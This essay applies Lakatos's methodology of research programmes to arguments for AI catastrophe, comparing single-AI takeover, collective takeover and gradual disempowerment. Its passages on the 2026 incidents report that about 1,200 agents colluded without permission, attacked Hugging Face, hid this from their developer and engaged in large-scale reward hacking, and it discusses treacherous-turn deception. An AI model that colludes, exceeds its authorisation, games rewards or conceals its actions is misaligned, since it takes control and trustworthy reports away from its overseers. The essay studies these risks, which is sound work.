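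Nobody seems to have divided the arguments for AI catastrophe into a core and a belt, and no group of adherents has agreed on a core. The three candidates below are therefore proposals. We can judge each one by how writers responded when someone challenged it.

### Three candidates for the hard core

- *One winner*: one AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
- *Combined power*: AI systems together will hold more power than people, and the systems' aims will prevail.
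- *Lost control*: advanced AI could permanently end human control.

| Version | One winner | Combined power | Lost control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single dominant AI | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Collective takeover | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Gradual disempowerment | Does not fit | Fits on a broad reading of "aims" | Fits |
| Accumulative risk | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits, if permanent collapse counts as losing control |
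| Deliberate handover | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |

People treated the prediction of a single winner as a conclusion that could change, not as the core of the old argument. Bostrom inferred it from estimates of how long a takeoff would last and how far apart the leading projects would be, so anyone who changed the estimates had to reconsider it. Kokotajlo did so when he found that his corrected argument about slow takeoffs supported nearly the opposite conclusion. Bostrom had also described disasters without a winner in his papers of 2002 and 2004. If the prediction had been the core, adherents would have protected it by changing other assumptions, and every later version would belong to a new programme. *Why do we need social singularity?* comes close to this view by describing the gradual scenarios as a new class.

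Yudkowsky comes closer to protecting the claim, since he changed his account of how AI would acquire bad goals but still expected a single AI to dominate. But he also argued in 2022 that several superintelligences could coordinate well enough to act as one, in which case it would not matter how many there were.

If combined power was the core, the number of AI systems belongs in the belt, like the number of planets in Newton's programme. Bostrom assumed one dominant system and Karnofsky assumed hundreds of millions of copies, but both attributed the catastrophe to AI with goals that people don't share and enough power to achieve them.

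Gradual disempowerment fits this core less neatly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that civilisation can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its instructions. An AI that runs a company's advertising exactly as the company asked has no separate aim that could prevail. The scenario fits only if an aim the AI was given, such as the company's profit target, counts as the AI's own. Davidson's strongest version, in which half-aligned systems divert nearly all resources to worthless projects, fits either way.

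The old argument does not cover accumulative risk, because all the AI systems involved could be weaker than humanity right up to the collapse. It also does not cover a free handover, because AI becomes more powerful than people only after they give it their power, so its greater power cannot explain why they did.

All the arguments share the claim that humans could lose control to AI, but this claim does not explain how that would happen, because it is the conclusion the arguments were supposed to establish. Similarly, in the 1850s, doctors who blamed cholera on bad air and John Snow, who blamed contaminated water, agreed that the disease could kill thousands of Londoners but held different theories of its cause.

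Lakatos had studied a related problem in mathematics. Leonhard Euler conjectured that if you take the number of corners of a solid with flat faces, subtract the edges and add the faces, you always get 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. A defender of the conjecture can exclude solids with holes, then exclude the next exception, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conjecture then ends up covering only the solids for which it is true. An argument for AI catastrophe could become uninformative in the opposite way, if people widened its conclusion. If extinction, poverty and a comfortable life without influence all count as lost control, very few outcomes would show that the argument was wrong.

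Combined power is therefore the best of the three. It explains how the catastrophe happens, and it excludes some versions.

### Would a rescue be a fault?

The dates mostly count against critics' suspicion that later writers chose their premises to rescue the old argument's conclusion. Christiano already doubted in 2014 that a small group could get far enough ahead of everyone else, and Kulveit and colleagues cite Bostrom's 2002 paper as a forerunner of their own.

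Even if later writers were deliberately rescuing the old argument, that would not settle much. Le Verrier proposed the planet Neptune to save Newton's laws, and he was right. In 1930, the physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed an unseen particle, later called the neutrino, to save the law of conservation of energy, because some radioactive atoms seemed to lose energy that nobody could find. Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, objected to a textbook that justified the neutrino by the law it saved. He held that a new hypothesis has to predict novel facts as well as close a gap between theory and data. So we should ask what follows from the later writers' premises, whatever their motives were.

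### Have the new premises predicted anything?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prediction is novel in this sense only if it was not already part of conventional wisdom or made by any rival programme. This standard is hard for writers on AI risk to meet, because their rivals include both people who expect catastrophe by another route and sceptics who expect none.

Writers who no longer expected a sudden jump thought weak AI systems would misbehave visibly before any system could take over. Carlsmith, for example, wrote in 2021 that warning shots would probably come. Bostrom's treacherous turn allowed for much less warning, so the incidents of 2026 fit the later accounts better. But Garfinkel, who had lost most of his confidence in the classic argument, also expected people to see small versions of most safety problems first. The incidents are much stronger evidence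 for gradual progress, which he and Carlsmith both expected, than for catastrophe.

Unauthorised cooperation is a stronger case. Karnofsky's 2022 takeover scenario required it, and in 2025 Hammond and colleagues listed collusion among the risks of multiple AI agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated without permission. Of the cases in this debate, this one most resembles the prediction of Neptune, but the resemblance is weak. Astronomers found the planet within one degree of the position Le Verrier had calculated. Karnofsky only assumed that AI systems would coordinate, and he didn't derive when they would start or what they would want. What the agents did surprised Cotra, who had studied takeover risk for years.

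Gradual disempowerment has two implications that are more distinctive than a fall in workers' share of income, which ordinary economics also implies if machines can replace workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in human skills before AI can do the work. They also expect redistribution, a popular remedy, to weaken citizens politically even as it relieves their loss of income. If citizens live mainly on payments funded by AI, the state no longer depends on their taxes and gains economic leverage over them.

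Kulveit and colleagues predict that voters will lose influence if the state pays most of their income out of AI profits. Supporters of a basic income often predict the reverse, that people with a secure income will be more independent. If a country paid most of its citizens' income this way for twenty years and its voters kept as much say as before, Kulveit and colleagues would be wrong. Their prediction is new, but it is untested because no country has tried this on that scale.

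The idea of accumulative risk can also be tested. If AI is weakening society's resilience, society should take longer to recover from shocks of a given size as AI spreads. A researcher could compare how long similar power cuts or cyberattacks lasted in different years, although changes in maintenance would also affect the result.

In Lakatos's terms, the later versions of the argument show some theoretical progress, because they predict new facts. They show little empirical progress, because the predictions that observers have confirmed so far are either too vague to impress a sceptic or ones that sceptics also made.

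### Do researchers still work on the same problems?

Revisions can yield correct predictions and still be patchwork if they don't follow from the programme's positive heuristic. Bostrom's 2014 book gave researchers fairly definite problems to solve before anyone built a very capable system. They had to work out how to give it the right aims and how to limit what it could do.

Bostrom began with one AI in a world that hardly responds. Later writers added rival AIs, and then companies, voters and armies. Each addition could be seen as removing a simplification, as Newton did in his series of models when he gave the planets size. However, Newton could apply the same law of gravitation to every planet he added, while the theory of a misaligned AI does not help predict what a parliament will do once the state no longer needs taxpayers.

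Most of the problems Bostrom raised still apply to collective takeover. If developers aligned every AI system, none would join a takeover, so aligning individual systems would still be a solution. Researchers also have to study collusion between AI systems and whether AI monitors are reliable.

Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. They call for research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to preserve human values and influence in a whole civilisation of people, institutions and AI systems. They would draw on economics, political science, anthropology and systems ecology. Their nearer-term proposals include:

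- compulsory human oversight of critical decisions
- limits on AI systems' right to own assets
- taxes on AI revenue that subsidise human participation in important sectors
- AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with other AI systems.

They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the reason companies have to get around it.

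A researcher could spend a career testing whether models lie without working on these problems, which is the best evidence that gradual disempowerment is a new programme. The strength of that evidence depends partly on who is right about the danger. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson asked why people could not respond to such problems as they emerged. He thought the convincing scenarios involve either misaligned AI or a few people with most of the power. If he is right, alignment work still covers much of the danger, although it does little about the concentration of power.

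Some writers accept both sets of problems. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario even if developers solve alignment. He also thinks things could go wrong earlier and more dramatically, especially if developers fail to solve alignment, so he adds the gradual risk to the sudden one rather than replacing the sudden risk with it.

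Believing two arguments does not make them one programme, though. Lakatos discussed this as the "tacking paradox". Suppose someone adds to Newton's laws the claim that a certain lake contains an unknown species of fish. If a biologist then catches the fish, the enlarged theory has predicted a novel fact, but physics has not advanced. Lakatos thought an addition must be connected to the original theory by more than the word "and".

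The same objection applies to a list of unrelated routes to disaster. Takeover and gradual disempowerment are related, because people who had already handed factories, police and armies to AI for commercial reasons would find a takeover harder to resist. But this connection depends on how weak people have become, whereas Bostrom's argument was mainly about what an AI would want and be able to do.

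### Can prosperity hide a loss of influence?

Kulveit and colleagues expect relative disempowerment to come with strong growth and apparent prosperity, "potentially masking" the shift in economic power. If people became poorer instead, that would fit absolute disempowerment. Neither rising nor falling living standards would count against the argument, so a critic can reasonably ask what evidence would count against it.

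The older argument already had a similar weakness. Bostrom allowed that an AI's friendly behavior could hide bad aims, just as Kulveit and colleagues allow that prosperity could hide people's loss of influence.

Effects that nobody can detect are sometimes real. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly over the year against more distant ones. For nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory, nobody could detect this shift. His followers said that the stars were too far away. This was a respectable reply, though it sounds like an excuse, because it implied that a good enough instrument would detect the shift. Better instruments did so in 1838.

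People can also disagree about what an instrument measures. In the nineteenth century, followers of the chemist William Prout believed that every element's atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's, but chlorine's was measured at 35.5. Lakatos pointed out that this contradicted them only if the chemists' purification procedures had really isolated a single pure element. Chemists later learned that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with different weights. Similarly, unless prosperous people are necessarily in charge, rising income doesn't show that people still have influence. Kulveit and colleagues deny that prosperity guarantees control, which is fair as long as they offer a better measure.

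They propose tracking AI's share of output and its role in company decisions, culture and lawmaking. They would also track how much AI systems spend without supervision, how common and deep relationships between people and AI become, how complex laws are, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

Most of these figures would measure how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed measures do not distinguish between uses that empower people and uses that disempower them. If AI writes everybody's code, programmers may have lost something important or may just have a very good tool. The post suggests adding interviews and other social research. Kulveit and colleagues list the same distinction among their open questions.

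It helps to separate two things that their argument connects, whether institutions need people and whether institutions do what people want:

| | Institutions do what people want | Institutions no longer do what people want |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions still need people | Little evidence either way | Something else has gone wrong |
| Institutions no longer need people | Evidence against gradual disempowerment | Evidence for gradual disempowerment |

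Figures on AI use can only help to place a country in one of the table's rows. To choose between the columns, researchers need to know whether people still get their way, and of the proposed measures, the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms comes closest to showing this. Suppose, with invented figures, that when at least 60% of voters want a law changed, the legislature changes it within four years half the time. AI's share of all work then rises from 10% to 80%. Measuring the legislature's rate again fifteen years later would be a fair test of the argument. A rate still near half would count against it, while a fall to a tenth that no war or coup explains would support it.

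RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* offers another measure, based on *decisive* groups, whose members can settle a choice if they agree. In a council of nine that votes by simple majority, any five members are decisive, so every member can matter. If the council always adopts what its chair and an AI adviser agree on, the other eight no longer matter. RAND's model ends with one minimal group that is decisive for every choice, and researchers could monitor how far an institution is from that end state. RAND recommends testing whether AI systems reduce the number of people in decisive groups or influence which options reach human decision-makers. But the last decisive group might be three powerful people, so the end state would not show that all humans had lost control.

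One way to defend gradual disempowerment against a contrary result would be to say that AI had not yet replaced enough people. That reply would be reasonable if AI did 30% of all work but unconvincing if it did 95%. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that finding the thresholds is an open research question. Unless they name one before the results are known, they could postpone the test indefinitely.

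The other loophole is harder to close. If culture made by AI changes what voters want, a legislature could follow every opinion poll even though people controlled nothing. Researchers could test for this by comparing heavy users of AI with similar people who rarely use it, but only while enough people still rarely use it. *Who's in Charge?* began to measure how AI affects individuals' judgement.

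Measurements taken today also cannot confirm that a loss of human influence is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* places human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but a low value describes only the time of the assessment. Later events could count against a claim of permanence. If a country's institutions stopped responding to its people and voters later regained control, the loss there would not have been permanent, and losses elsewhere might not be either.

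Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 forecast by Critch that is easier to check because it has dates. He gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. If people are plainly still in control in 2041, at most 10 of the remaining 60 points, or about 17%, would be left for this outcome, ignoring other dangers. That should make Critch much less worried, though a single result would not refute his forecast.

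### Have the goalposts moved?

In 2020, Matthew Barnett asked why researchers kept changing their arguments. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares, who had kept their argument, of holding a theory that "only ever explains data after the fact". The three have a stake in the dispute, since they run an AI company, Mechanize, and write that critics say its work will destroy the world.

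According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models or expect systems with such capabilities to be easy to make friendly. When shown evidence that seems to challenge their view, the two reply that it was compatible with their theory all along. For example, they argue that an AI trained to seem friendly would seem friendly whatever its motives. The critics compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office of plotting to poison everyone. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

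This is a good objection to any theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence. Some of the essay's own evidence has held up better than the rest. The essay said in November 2025 that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were not plotting that either, but they organised in large numbers and none of them alerted OpenAI. The essay also named *reward hacking*, in which an AI gets a high score by cheating, as one of the most plausible future risks because existing systems already did it. That forecast did fairly well, since the July attack was reward hacking on a large scale.

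Lakatos's own example of moved goalposts was Marxism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marxists predicted that the working class would become absolutely poorer and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially developed society. Instead, living standards rose and the revolution came in Russia. Marxists later explained both facts, the first with a theory of imperialism. Lakatos asked what novel fact Marxism had predicted since about 1917.

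To show that writers on AI risk have done the same, a critic would need to find early predictions that failed and later explanations that saved the theory. Yudkowsky is the best candidate, because he was wrong about deep learning but kept his conclusion. Christiano had no failure to explain, because he had never expected a small group to win. Others accepted that the evidence had gone against them. Garfinkel lowered his estimate of the risk, and most of the researchers who answered the 2020 survey had come to think the dominant-AI scenario less likely.

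Defenders of the older argument have replied that critics ask for the wrong kind of evidence. On the EA Forum, a reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected to the demand for empirical evidence alone and linked that demand to "logical rudeness", roughly the habit of avoiding an argument instead of answering it.

*Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, by the philosopher John Norton, offers a better defence. For most of its history, atomism was unfalsifiable because atoms were too small to detect. Norton considers this a proper concern but thinks it would have been ham-fisted to class atomism with nineteenth-century spiritualism. His example is a reason not to dismiss a theory just because nobody can test it yet, but it doesn't justify confidence in the theory. A claim that nobody can check becomes more suspicious as its defenders become more certain.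 Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that everyone will die, therefore need more evidence than Carlsmith, who puts the risk at 5%, or Kulveit and colleagues, who say that gradual disempowerment could plausibly happen.

### What if a hard core can change?

Asking whether a change reached the core assumes that a programme cannot give up its core and remain the same programme. The American philosopher Larry Laudan rejected this assumption in 1977. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change*, he held that scientists work in *research traditions*, in which even the most basic elements can change. Some Aristotelians stopped believing that motion in a void is impossible, and some Newtonians stopped believing that all matter must have inertial mass. Laudan saw no reason to say that either group had left its tradition.

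On this view, people could have given up the idea of a single dominant AI without starting a new tradition, even if that idea was once the core of the old one. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if everything in a tradition can change, the line between changing a tradition and replacing it looks arbitrary. Someone who put Bostrom and Kulveit in one tradition could also include Hanson, who worked on many of the same questions and reached a different answer.

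There is a lot of continuity in the community making these arguments. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, thank Carl Shulman, who had argued with Christiano about gradual loss of control in 2019. But this continuity doesn't show that the old argument was merely revised, because a community can survive the replacement of its main theory, as astronomers did when they accepted Einstein's account of Mercury's orbit.

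Laudan judged traditions by how well they solve problems, including conceptual ones, and he allowed that a change could be progress even if it left a theory with less empirical support. Dropping the assumption of a single winner removed one conceptual problem, Hanson's question of why one project would get so far ahead of everybody else, but it created new ones, such as why rival AI systems would cooperate and why people would not repair their institutions. Writers have so far answered these mostly with scenarios, so it is too early to call the change progress.

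It may also be too early to look for a core, since cores form slowly. Lakatos distinguished mature science, which consists of research programmes, from an immature stage of patched-up trial and error. People have argued about AI catastrophe in detail for only about 25 years. Judging progress by Lakatos's standard also seems to require a measure of how much empirical content a theory has, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Without one, we can't calculate whether Kulveit and colleagues added more content with their claims about institutions than they lost by dropping the claim that an AI will seize power.

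Any verdict now could also change, because *Gradual Disempowerment* is less than two years old. By comparison, physicists did not detect the neutrino until 1956, 26 years after Pauli proposed it, and Lakatos thought it very doubtful whether the research programme built on it was progressive or degenerating between 1936 and 1950.

### Warnings and theories

An argument for precaution does not have to meet the standards of a scientific theory. An engineer who warns that a dam may fail does not have to predict a novel fact. If the dam has a 5% chance of failing and its failure would kill 10,000 people, the expected loss is 500 lives, whether or not the warning belongs to a progressive research programme.

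Lakatos's tests still matter, because they affect how probable we should think the danger is. Suppose someone gives gradual disempowerment a 10% chance, then decides its premises are patchwork and lowers the estimate to 2%. A 2% chance could easily justify paying statisticians to collect the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose. It might not justify banning AI in whole industries, because that would give up large benefits.

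People who act on a warning may also prevent the events that would have confirmed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Lakatos probably agreed with Popper that large-scale history is unpredictable, so no progressive research programme could foretell the fate of capitalism. The most anyone could have is a conditional theory, such as the economist Thomas Piketty's view that inequality is likely to grow under capitalism unless something unexpected happens or people decide to act. Gradual disempowerment is more defensible as a conditional theory. If people limit AI because of it and keep their influence, that outcome will not show that the theory was wrong.

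The same thing happened with the millennium bug. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster. Sceptics point to countries that spent much less and also had few serious failures.

Countries will probably differ in how much authority they give AI, so researchers may be able to make a similar comparison. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that limit AI's authority to give up economic benefits, and fear that the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least influence. The best evidence against their argument would be a country that set few limits on AI, let it take over nearly all work, and decades later still had a government that its people could overrule.
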